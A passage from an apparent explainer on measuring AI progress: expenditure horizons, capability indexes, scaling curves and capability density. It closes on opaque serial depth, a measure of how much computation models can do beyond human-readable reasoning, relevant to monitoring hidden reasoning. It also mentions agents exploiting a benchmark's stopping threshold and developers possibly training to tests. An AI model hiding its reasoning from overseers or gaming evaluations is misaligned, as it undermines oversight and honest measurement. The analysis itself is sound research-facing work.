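METR then ran six models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a training time of 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. The agents had 32 GPUs for their experiments, which took 70–90% of the money in most runs. Training times vary by chance, so if a solution seemed to make progress, METR re-ran it at least 40 times.

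GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no speedup beyond noise, so their expenditure horizons were $0. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. METR considers this equivalent to one or two human contributions. All of these horizons are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates went into the speedrun.

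The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer called GPT-5.5's faster data loading the "coolest one", but considered most of the other changes to be fiddling with settings. Some changes exploited the exact error level at which the run ends, for example by freezing part of the network once the error was almost low enough.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

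| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people are 2.5 times cheaper than METR assumed, Opus 4.8's horizon shrinks by a factor of 27 and falls below GPT-5.5's. At the higher human costs, each horizon is close to the agent's final speedup multiplied by the human cost of 1%, because the agents' curves are nearly flat by then. The $14,400 figure is above the spending limit, so the calculation apparently relies on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more. The speedups of 1% and 1.5% are therefore more reliable than the dollar figures calculated from them.

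Other features of the experiment could have made the agents look worse than they are. METR thinks its scaffold led them to waste money on experiments, although it doubts that fixing this would change the horizons much. Record 78 also included work by AI, so some of the improvements that agents find easily may already have been made. The agents could instead look better than they are if developers had trained their models on the speedrun, and METR doesn't know whether they had. It discarded earlier runs from record 12 because some models remembered later records, but no model showed knowledge of records after 78.

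METR did one main run per model and did not test people working with agents, which is how most researchers use them. The experiment also left out the newest models of the time, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Stronger models have appeared since then, so $3,300 may no longer be the limit.

### When agents win at every budget

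An agent has a finite expenditure horizon only if people catch up with it at some budget. Suppose a new Agent C in the earlier example gets a 2% speedup for every $1,000. It beats the engineer at every budget, so the curves never cross and it has no finite horizon. Even when the curves do cross, the horizon is unreliable if they run nearly parallel, because a small error in either one moves the crossing a long way.

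The cost of reaching a fixed score still works as a measure. Agent C needs $1,500 for a 3% speedup and the engineer needs $3,000, so the agent costs half as much. METR notes that this kind of ratio remains useful when agents outperform people throughout. Here the ratio is the same at every target score, but when it varies, the target has to be reported with it.

The cost per success also remains finite, and the expert no longer affects Erol and colleagues' calculation because the model is always cheaper. The score at a fixed budget doesn't involve people, so it works until the test saturates. METR would describe agents' continuing progress on a problem like NanoGPT in dollars per 1% improvement, as it now does for people.

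### The token limit behind a time horizon

A time horizon is a score at a fixed budget converted into hours, so it depends on how many tokens the tester allows. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the 80% horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14 hours when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task.

Token limits mostly affect long tasks. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs grows as a power of the time a person needs, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long takes an agent five to ten times as many tokens. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week's work takes billions. The Last Ones is a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

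The token limit also affects the growth rate, because newer models make better use of large budgets. For models released over the preceding year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A doubling time of five months at the lower limit would become about three months at the higher one.

METR tries to avoid the problem by setting its limits high enough for success rates to level off. Anyone else who measures a horizon can check for it by running part of the suite again with twice the budget. If the horizon rises noticeably, the first figure was only a lower bound. Either way, evaluators should publish the token limit with the result.

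Generous limits raise the opposite worry, that longer horizons may have been bought with more money. Ord points out that if costs grow faster than horizons, agents become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen. If the 3% covers only one attempt, the cost per success would still be only about 6%, since half of attempts at that horizon fail. AISI's exponent also suggests that the tokens needed grow no faster than human time. On this evidence, higher spending does not account for the growth in horizons on software tasks. But in the NanoGPT runs most of the money went on experiments, so the 3% is a poor guide to research that needs a lot of computing.

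## Scoring a model from many tests

Time horizons and cost curves both require someone to run agents on a chosen set of tasks. A capability index takes less work because it combines scores already published. The simplest kind is an average, such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to agent tasks, programming, scientific reasoning and general tests. In January 2026 the company replaced three older tests with new ones, and the best score fell from 73 to 50 even though the models had not become worse, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. An average also works only if every model takes the same tests, so it can't compare models from years that have no useful test in common.

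Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the ECI to get around this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method uses whatever scores exist to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty at the same time. Epoch AI's summary of the same name for general readers compares this to chess, where both players and puzzles have ratings. A player's results on rated puzzles can be used to estimate their strength even if nobody else has tried the same puzzles.

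### The formula

The predicted score of a model on a test is

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)).

- *C* is the capability of the model.
- *D* is the difficulty of the test, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%.
- *α* is the slope of the test. It is large if the questions are all about equally hard, and small if they range from easy to very hard.
- *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is the S-shaped logistic curve that METR also uses.

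In METR's version, *C* is the logarithm of the time horizon and *D* is the logarithm of the time a human takes to do the task. Ho and colleagues instead infer *D* from the models' scores, so they don't need to time anyone, but their index has no natural unit.

Rearranging the formula gives ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) = *α*(*C* − *D*), where *s* is the score. The left side, the log-odds of the score, is 0 for a score of 50%, about 1 for 73%, about 2 for 88% and about −2 for 12%.

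### An example with two tests and three models

Suppose three models have these scores:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 12% |
| Model Y | 88% | 50% |
| Model Z | Not tested | 88% |

The three capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes make seven unknowns, but two of these can be set freely. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference *C* − *D* matters. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Setting the Easy test's difficulty to 0 therefore fixes the zero of the scale, and setting its slope to 1 fixes the size of the unit. That leaves five unknowns to estimate from five scores.

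1. On the Easy test, the log-odds now equal the capability, so Model X has *C* = 1 and Model Y has *C* = 2.
2. On the Hard test, Model Y's score of 50% means that the difficulty equals its capability, so *D* = 2. Model X's score gives *α*(1 − 2) = −2, so *α* = 2.
3. Model Z's score on the Hard test gives 2(*C* − 2) = 2, so *C* = 3.
4. To get friendlier numbers, one can pick two models as anchors, say Model X at 130 and Model Z at 150. The index is then 120 + 10*C*, and Model Y gets 140.

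The fit also predicts that Model Z would score *σ*(3), or 95%, on the Easy test, and anyone could check this by running it.

The example works because two models took both tests. If Model X had skipped the Hard test, that test's slope could have any positive value. Model Z would still score higher than Model Y, but by an unknown amount.

### Fitting 1,324 scores

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. They left out models with results on three tests or fewer, to ensure enough overlap. They also left out agents with scaffolds built for a particular test, since those would make the underlying model look too capable. Where a model had several results on the same test, they used the best.

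No set of values can reproduce all 1,324 scores exactly, so the fitting program minimizes the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on extreme values. This takes a few seconds. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 1.81, o1 2.28 and GPT-5 2.65. Ho and colleagues suggest interpreting these values by comparing them with the gap between two familiar models. For example, o1-mini, at 2.16, is about half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" above GPT-4.

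### The public ECI scale

The ECI stretches and shifts these values so that its two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, score 130 and 150. With the paper's figures, one unit of capability would equal about 24 ECI points, and GPT-4 would score about 125. The current values differ a little because Epoch AI has since added data and changed the fitting method.

*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a new method meant to give better estimates of uncertainty. The method produces many sets of plausible values for the models, rather than one best value for each. The share of sets in which one model scores higher than another is the probability that it has the higher capability.

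Epoch AI now also assumes that actual scores vary less around the predicted score when it is near 0% or 100%. Epoch AI's formula implies a standard deviation of 2*n*√(*μ*(1 − *μ*)), where *μ* is the predicted score and *n* is the amount of noise in the test. With *n* = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points at a predicted score of 50% and about 4 at 95%.

The two anchor models have no error bars because their values are fixed by definition. Every other model's error bars show the uncertainty in its position relative to those two. All the values come from one joint fit, so a model's ECI can change when new results for other models arrive, and two models are best compared using values from the same day.

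Some scores come from the models' developers, who may publish only their best results. Epoch AI reduces this problem by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards, but it can't prevent developers from training models to do well on popular tests. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download) do this more aggressively. If so, open-weight models are further behind the leading closed models than their ECI scores imply.

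GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, but between February 2024 and July 2026 the top model changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks, so an ECI value quoted as "the frontier" needs a date. The gaps between successive leaders have also shrunk, so it matters more whether the top models' error bars overlap.

Epoch also calculates separate ECIs for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Their scales match the general one. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 160, but worse on other tests. A model gets an ECI for a domain only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two of that domain's tests, because results near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

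### Anthropic's and METR's versions

Other organisations have adopted the method. Anthropic fits its own version, the AECI, to a mix of internal and external tests, and includes models it has not released. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the method, traces the AECI to Anthropic's risk evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. METR used the AECI in a November 2026 investigation of whether Anthropic's progress has sped up. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the investigation at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also has its own index, the MCI, which Kinniment and colleagues report alongside time horizons.

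Values on different indexes of this kind can't be compared directly. The zero and the unit are free choices, as in the worked example, so 155 on one index might correspond to 2.9 or 700 on another. Two indexes with the same two anchor models would agree on those models, but not necessarily on any others. If one index contained mostly programming tests, a model that had improved mainly at programming would rank higher there than on a broader index. The five-point gap between a mathematics ECI and a general ECI is an example of this, though both use the same anchors and much of the same data.

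Scores on one index can be converted to another only if the two indexes have several models in common. One can then plot the shared models' scores on one index against their scores on the other and see whether a straight line fits. Two shared models are too few, because a straight line always passes through two points. Growth rates within one index can be compared without any conversion, for example to check whether the AECI rose twice as fast this year as last year.

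### Ratings from head-to-head votes

Elo ratings, which chess players use, rest on the same mathematics, with an opponent in place of a test. In the underlying Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength *S*, and player *i* beats player *j* with probability *S*ᵢ/(*S*ᵢ + *S*ⱼ). A player twice as strong as the opponent wins two games out of three. An Elo rating *R* is the logarithm of this strength, multiplied by a constant:

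probability that *i* beats *j* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

This is *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*)) again, with one player's rating as *C*, the other's as *D*, and a slope *α* of about 0.0058 for every pair. A lead of 120 points means odds of about 2 to 1, and a lead of 400 points means 10 to 1.

The best-known ratings of this kind for AI come from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers without knowing which models wrote them. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the overall ratings for mid-October, from which one can calculate how often each model should beat the leader if ties are ignored:

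| Rank | Model | Rating | Expected share of wins against the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1525 | – |
| 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 47% |
| 16 | Kimi K3 Max | 1488 | 45% |
| 30 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1476 | 43% |

The 30th model on the list would still win 43% of votes against the first. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, shares third place with the much newer Claude Fable 5, both at 1504. Either they are about equally good at what Arena's users ask, or the users can't tell the difference. Either way, the ratings are a poor guide to work that only the strongest models can do.

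IT之家 points out that Arena's ratings reflect users' preferences and should not be compared across leaderboards. Each leaderboard has its own zero, so Qwen3.8 Max's ratings of 1483 overall and 1672 for building web pages don't show that it is better at building web pages.

Elo has one advantage over the ECI, which is that a 100-point gain improves a player's odds by the same factor against every opponent if the Bradley–Terry model holds. A gain in ECI has different effects on different tests because their slopes differ. In the worked example, one more unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 on the Easy test and by 7.4 on the Hard test. An Elo interval therefore has a definite meaning, but only in terms of winning votes, which take a lot of human effort to collect.

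### Can one number describe a model?

A single *C* for each model makes sense only if models that are good at one kind of task tend to be good at others. Epoch AI checked this by comparing how different tests rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation across 17 tests was 0.73. It was only slightly higher for two tests in the same category, such as two coding tests (0.79), than for tests in different categories (0.68).

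These correlations would be better evidence of a single underlying capability if the models were all of a similar age. In a primary school, taller children have larger vocabularies, because both height and vocabulary increase with age. Among children of the same age, the correlation would mostly disappear. AI models likewise improve at almost everything from year to year, so tests that cover many years of models will rank them in much the same order even if the skills are barely related. Epoch acknowledges this and gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from a version of GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5. Calculating the correlations separately for models released within the same six months would be a better test, although few models have enough scores in common.

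Ho and colleagues also examined how well one number per model accounts for the scores, using *R*², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. It averaged 0.71 on tests with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on tests with more than 40. Because the fit included these scores, the averages measure how well the index summarises known results, not how well it would predict new ones.

To test the index on data not used to fit it, Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models with a METR time horizon to relate capability to the logarithm of the horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The index predicted them better than a typical single test, with an *R*² of 0.85 against a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual tests that had enough data for the same comparison. But these models also came from different years, which makes prediction easier. A stricter check would be to refit the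 index without some of the test scores and measure how closely it predicts them.

The prediction errors show where a single number describes a model poorly. On SWE-bench Verified, the index predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, a test with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take these errors as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

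Greg Burnham of Epoch AI reached a similar result with a principal components analysis, a method for finding the few patterns that explain most of the differences in a dataset. Ho and colleagues report that two patterns explained most of the variation in test scores. One was roughly general capability. The other, which Burnham called "Claudiness", was strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

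A single score thus works well for comparing models from different years, which differ greatly in general capability, but is much less useful for choosing between two models from the same month. If both have an ECI of 155 and the job is programming, their scores on programming tests are a better guide. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model can have a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

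### The curve sets the intervals

Epoch claims that the ECI has equal intervals, but this assumes that scores follow a logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves are possible, and the worked example shows how much the choice of curve can matter.

One alternative, 1 − exp(−e^*x*), rises slowly from 0 and approaches 100% quickly. Its mirror image, exp(−e^(−*x*)), rises quickly from 0 and approaches 100% slowly. Both can reproduce the five scores exactly, as the logistic curve does:

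| Assumed curve | Z's lead over Y, compared with Y's lead over X | Predicted score of Z on the Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Equal | 95% |
| Approaches 100% quickly | About two thirds as large | 95% |
| Approaches 100% slowly | About one and a half times as large | 97% |

All three curves put the models in the same order. But if the models came out a year apart, progress would look steady with the first curve, slower with the second and faster with the third. Testing Model Z on the Easy test would hardly help distinguish the curves, because their predictions for it are so close.

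Results from dozens of tests and many models provide more information about the right shape of the curve. But using that information requires assuming that every test has the same kind of curve apart from its difficulty and slope, and there is no strong reason to expect this of both chess puzzles and software repairs. Some tests clearly depart from a plain logistic curve, because guessing on multiple-choice questions raises the bottom of the curve and errors in the questions lower the top.

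*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides evidence that the order of models is much more reliable than the distances between them. The paper estimates the quality of AI models from their test scores with a similar method, then calculates how fast prices fall for a given quality. Removing tests with signs of contamination, meaning that models may have seen the questions in training, hardly changed the ranking (the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.998). But it shifted the estimated annual change in price by 0.49 log points, which is two thirds of the original estimate, a fall of 0.73 log points or about 52% a year. A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that the estimated size of an improvement is reliable.

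### Tests built around current models

Like METR's task suite, the ECI needs tests that the best models have not saturated. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay that uses the ECI to analyse tests, compares tests to instruments that respond only within a limited range. A test's difficulty sets the middle of its range, and its slope sets the width. On the Hard test in the worked example, a gain of 0.1 units of capability adds about five percentage points to the score of a model near 50%. For a model two units more capable, which already scores 98%, the same gain adds about a third of a point, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

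New tests often have the opposite problem. Most models still score close to zero on them, which gives little information about how hard they are. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. The estimates should improve as stronger models take them.

It is harder to correct for the fact that people write tests for the models they have. A test that every current model passes or fails is of little use to developers, so new tests tend to cover skills that current models have only partly mastered. More than half of the tests that Ho and colleagues list date from 2024 or later. The older tests include many questions about common sense, reading and general knowledge, while the newer ones include many tasks in programming, mathematics and using a computer. The low end of the scale therefore mostly measures different skills from the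 high end. A rise from 100 to 110 may mainly mean that a model answers questions better, while a rise from 140 to 150 may mainly mean that it is better at writing code and solving problems in many steps.

Changes in the mixture of tests can distort the apparent rate of progress. Suppose developers start training models mainly for programming, and test-makers respond with many new programming tests. The new models will gain more on the index than they would have with the old mixture, even if they improve no faster at anything else. The reverse could happen if test-makers moved into fields where models improve slowly, such as nursing.

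A model's combined score also depends on how many tests cover each field, a weighting that nobody chose deliberately. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test into two of similar difficulty gives its questions almost twice the influence. A simplified example using averages shows the effect. One model scores 80% on code and 40% on images, and another scores 60% on both. With one test for each skill, they tie at 60%. Splitting the code test in two puts the first model ahead, 67% to 60%. Fitting the index to individual questions would solve this problem, but for many tests only the overall scores are available.

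Nearly all the tests also have answers that are easy to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned in its investigation of Anthropic that the AECI measures such tasks and could exaggerate the real improvement. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that gains in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to verify. Adding more tests of the same kind would shrink the error bars without reducing this bias.

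People who use an index can check how much their conclusion depends on the choice of tests by removing some tests and fitting the index again. Ho and colleagues have published their code, and a fit takes only seconds. It would be sensible to leave out all the programming tests, then all the tests from before 2024, and then any that models may have seen in training. Which of two models scores higher will usually stay the same, but the relative size of two improvements may change, so anyone who claims that one improvement was twice as large as another should publish the range of results.

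## Comparing architectures instead of single models

An index score measures one trained model, so a high score doesn't show that the model has a good architecture. Its developer may have used more data, more computation or better training. To compare two architectures, researchers have to train models of both kinds on the same data with the same amounts of computation, and tune the settings of each kind separately. A design that helps small models may not help large ones, so they also need to train models of several sizes and compare the curve of results for each architecture instead of a single score.

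### Prediction loss and scaling curves

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its prediction loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Even a tiny model's loss is informative, whereas its scores on most tests would be no better than guessing. Researchers can therefore use loss to compare designs without training expensive models.

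If model size and data grow in good proportion, the loss usually follows a power law in the training compute *C*:

*L* = *E* + *A* · *C*^(−*α*)

Here *E* is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text. The constant *A* and the exponent *α* depend on the design. A larger *α* means the rest of the loss falls faster as compute grows.

The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old design needs to match the new one. If the two designs differ only in *A*, the gain is the same at every scale. With *α* = 0.05, a 10% lower *A* gives a gain of (1/0.9)^20, or about 8.

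If the exponents differ, the gain depends on scale. Suppose two designs have the same *E* and *A*, but the old one has an exponent of 0.05 and the new one 0.06. The old design with compute *C*′ matches the new one with compute *C* when *C*′^0.05 = *C*^0.06. Then *C*′ = *C*^1.2, so the gain *C*′/*C* is *C*^0.2.

| Compute of the new design | Compute the old design needs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 4 × 10^3 | 4 |
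| 10^6 | 1.6 × 10^7 | 16 |
| 10^9 | 6.3 × 10^10 | 63 |

No single multiplier describes the new design, because its efficiency gain grows with compute. The fourfold gain measured at a thousand units of compute is too low by a factor of four at a million units. The gain also depends on which design's compute is used as the reference. The table uses the new design's compute; at 10^3 and 10^6 units of the old design's compute, the gains are only 3.2 and 10.

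### From LSTMs to transformers

Before 2017, many leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Transformers, which replaced them, process all the tokens in parallel and let each one draw on all the earlier ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute this change and later improvements save.

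The first experiments were ablations, which changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2. Multiplied together, the separate reductions implied that a modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured factor was only 7.9. Multiplying gains from separate experiments can therefore greatly exaggerate progress.

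They then trained each design at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. The exponent was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for one with four later improvements reversed, and 0.067 for an LSTM. These exponents mean that ten times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss by 19% for the modern transformer and 14% for the LSTM. The modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4. With these exponents, the gain nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

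Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 and get a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The change to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data for another 3.7. An earlier study of historical models put the total at 22,000 for 2012 to 2023. The extrapolation is too uncertain to show which figure is better. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP, moves the total to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The evidence that the gain grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any particular total.

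The apparent rate of progress also depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of their network for each token. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but remains about twice that of ordinary transformers. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by such an efficiency gain, so it needs a stated reference design.

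A fair comparison also requires tuning both designs with equal care. Researchers used to train LSTMs with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. When Gundlach and colleagues turned it off, the best loss of a small LSTM improved from 6.5 to 5.9. On their fitted LSTM curve, the same improvement would take about eight times the compute, as much as the whole measured gain of 7.9. Researchers have spent years tuning large transformers but have done little comparable work on LSTMs, so tuning could explain some of the difference at large scale.

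A scaling curve predicts the loss of a larger model of the same design, trained on the same kind of text, but it doesn't directly predict a test score or a time horizon. Better data can also matter as much as a better component. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. They also cite an estimate that training models to reason improves them as much as a tenfold increase in the compute of the first training stage. Their curves don't include that gain or any gain an agent gets from its tools.

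### Capability per parameter

When a model has to run on a phone, its size matters more than the compute used to train it. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposed "capability density" for such cases, defined as the number of parameters a reference design would need to match a model's performance, divided by the number the model actually has. A 3-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

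To calculate it, Xiao and colleagues go through these steps:

1. They train small reference models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, with varying amounts of data. They then fit the loss on test answers as *aN*^(−*α*) + *bD*^(−*β*), where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.
2. They fit an S-shaped curve that relates this loss to test scores. Most of the small models only guess at random, so this step uses larger open models as well.
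3. They take the score of the model they want to rate and run both curves backwards. This gives the size the reference design would need if its training data were fixed at 1 trillion tokens.
4. They divide that size by the model's actual size.

The highest density among 29 open models doubled about every 3.3 months, based on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The version published in November 2025 covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. Doubling every 3.5 months is an elevenfold increase per year. Xiao and colleagues cite MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024 that roughly matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral from four months earlier. The same team develops the MiniCPM models and trained its reference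 models on data from a later one.

Density is a poor measure of architecture because it doesn't hold data fixed. The reference design always gets 1 trillion training tokens, regardless of how many the rated model had. One can estimate the effect using constants that Gundlach and colleagues quote from a well-known scaling study. They give a reducible loss of 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would then have the same loss as one with 44 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens. The smaller model's density would be 6.3, although both models have the same design. If density doubles every 3.5 months, using ten times the data would look like about nine months of progress.

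The reference design also can't get below a certain loss with its data fixed, however large it becomes, so the formula gives no effective size for a model with a lower loss.

Leaked test questions raise density too. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) examines models trained on questions from MATH, one of the five tests Xiao and colleagues use. A single copy of the test in the training data pushed the loss below the level that clean data could reach with unlimited compute. The models had at most 344 million parameters, and the effect may differ in larger ones. But any benefit from leaked questions would count as density, and old tests have had more time to enter the training data of newer models.

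Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, argues that density doesn't describe everything a model can do. Better training can teach a model to solve reasoning problems with fewer parameters, but the model still has to store facts it can't work out, such as the founding year of an obscure university. Li wrote 1,400 questions about such facts, at seven levels of obscurity, and found that accuracy depended strongly on the number of parameters. Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.0013 per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law implies a rise of 0.0129 per month.

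Li may have strengthened the link with size by dropping questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong. Even so, the result is a tenth of the predicted rate, so density probably describes reasoning skills much better than knowledge. Li also found that the total size of a mixture-of-experts model predicts its knowledge better than the number of parameters it uses per token. Anyone calculating density for such a model should state which of the two numbers they divided by.

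Density can help predict how small a future model could be and still match today's scores on tests like these five. It doesn't show which of two models is more capable. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, performed best among the open models in 2024, but Xiao and colleagues use it as an example of poor density. They also rated models without tools and before the training that turns them into assistants.

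### How many steps fit into one pass

Two architectures can have the same size and loss but differ in how many steps in a row they can compute before writing a token. In a transformer, each layer uses the results of the layers below it, and information from the top layer can return to the bottom only after the model writes a token and reads it back in the next pass. A transformer with 60 layers can therefore do 60 layers of work in a row before writing a token. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, it can do 60,000.

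This matters only for calculations that have to happen in sequence. A circuit can add 1,024 numbers in ten steps, because it can add many pairs at the same time. Computer scientists widely believe that some other problems, including certain kinds of planning, can't be solved in so few steps, even by a very wide circuit.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this limit into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest calculation a system can do between points where people can read what it is doing. It counts steps in a circuit whose operations take at most two inputs, so adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* steps, rounded up. Their simplest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

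- The first layer takes 2 steps, a multiplication and an activation function (a simple operation on one number).
- The second layer takes 4 steps, a multiplication, two rounds of addition and an activation function.
- The output takes 3 steps, a multiplication and two rounds of addition.

The depth is therefore 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, hand calculation gives 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 27 times the parameters but only 2.6 times the depth. These are upper bounds, because a cleverer circuit might do the same work in fewer steps. An automatic calculator released by Brown-Cohen and colleagues takes seconds instead of hours, but its bounds are about 28% higher, so bounds are comparable only when they are calculated the same way.

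Researchers at Redwood Research proposed a more precise version. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give this approximation for a standard transformer with *L* layers, a width of *d* numbers per token and a text of *S* tokens:

depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. Applied to an invented model, the formula shows which changes matter:

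| Design | Depth |
|---|---|
| 60 layers, width 4,096, text of 131,072 tokens | 4,920 |
| Twice the width | 5,160 |
| Eight times the text | 5,100 |
| Twice the layers | 9,840 |
| The same 60 layers run four times per token | 19,680 |
| 1,000 reasoning steps passed on as activations instead of words | 4,920,000 |

Among openly available models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Making models larger in the usual way would not increase depth much, but passing activations (the numbers inside the network) from one step to the next would, because each step could then build on the last without the model writing any text.

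The measured depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. Google's DiffusionGemma writes by refining many tokens at once over a series of steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma? (2026)* puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model if people can't read what passes between the steps, but only 1.1 times if they can. Sheffield and colleagues count output as readable if the model learned to produce it from human material and the developer hasn't since introduced a new kind of output or given the output a new meaning. Written reasoning counts even if further training has garbled it. This fixed rule lets developers calculate the depth of a design before training it.

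OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows why such a measure can be useful. In September 2026, The Information reported that Astra runs some of its layers repeatedly for each token, an arrangement known as a looped transformer. According to Fortune (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers accused The Information of causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had limited the looping. Pachocki also said that the depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The number of layers alone would not be enough to check this claim, because 32 layers run twice have the same depth as 64 layers run once.

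*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes two objections. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-inventor of the Redwood measure, pointed out that OpenAI might later be able to raise the number of loops easily. Depth should therefore be reported for both the developer's current setting and the highest setting at which the model works well. Geoffrey Irving, who works on AI safety, reported that experts on circuits think a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low. If they are right, a depth in the thousands rules out few hidden calculations, though comparing two designs can still show which allows longer ones.

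Depth limits what a trained model can do in one pass, but doesn't show how much of that the model has learned to do. Data and later training can make one model much better than another of the same depth. Tools let a model do long calculations outside itself, usually by writing an instruction that people can read.

### Time horizons without written reasoning

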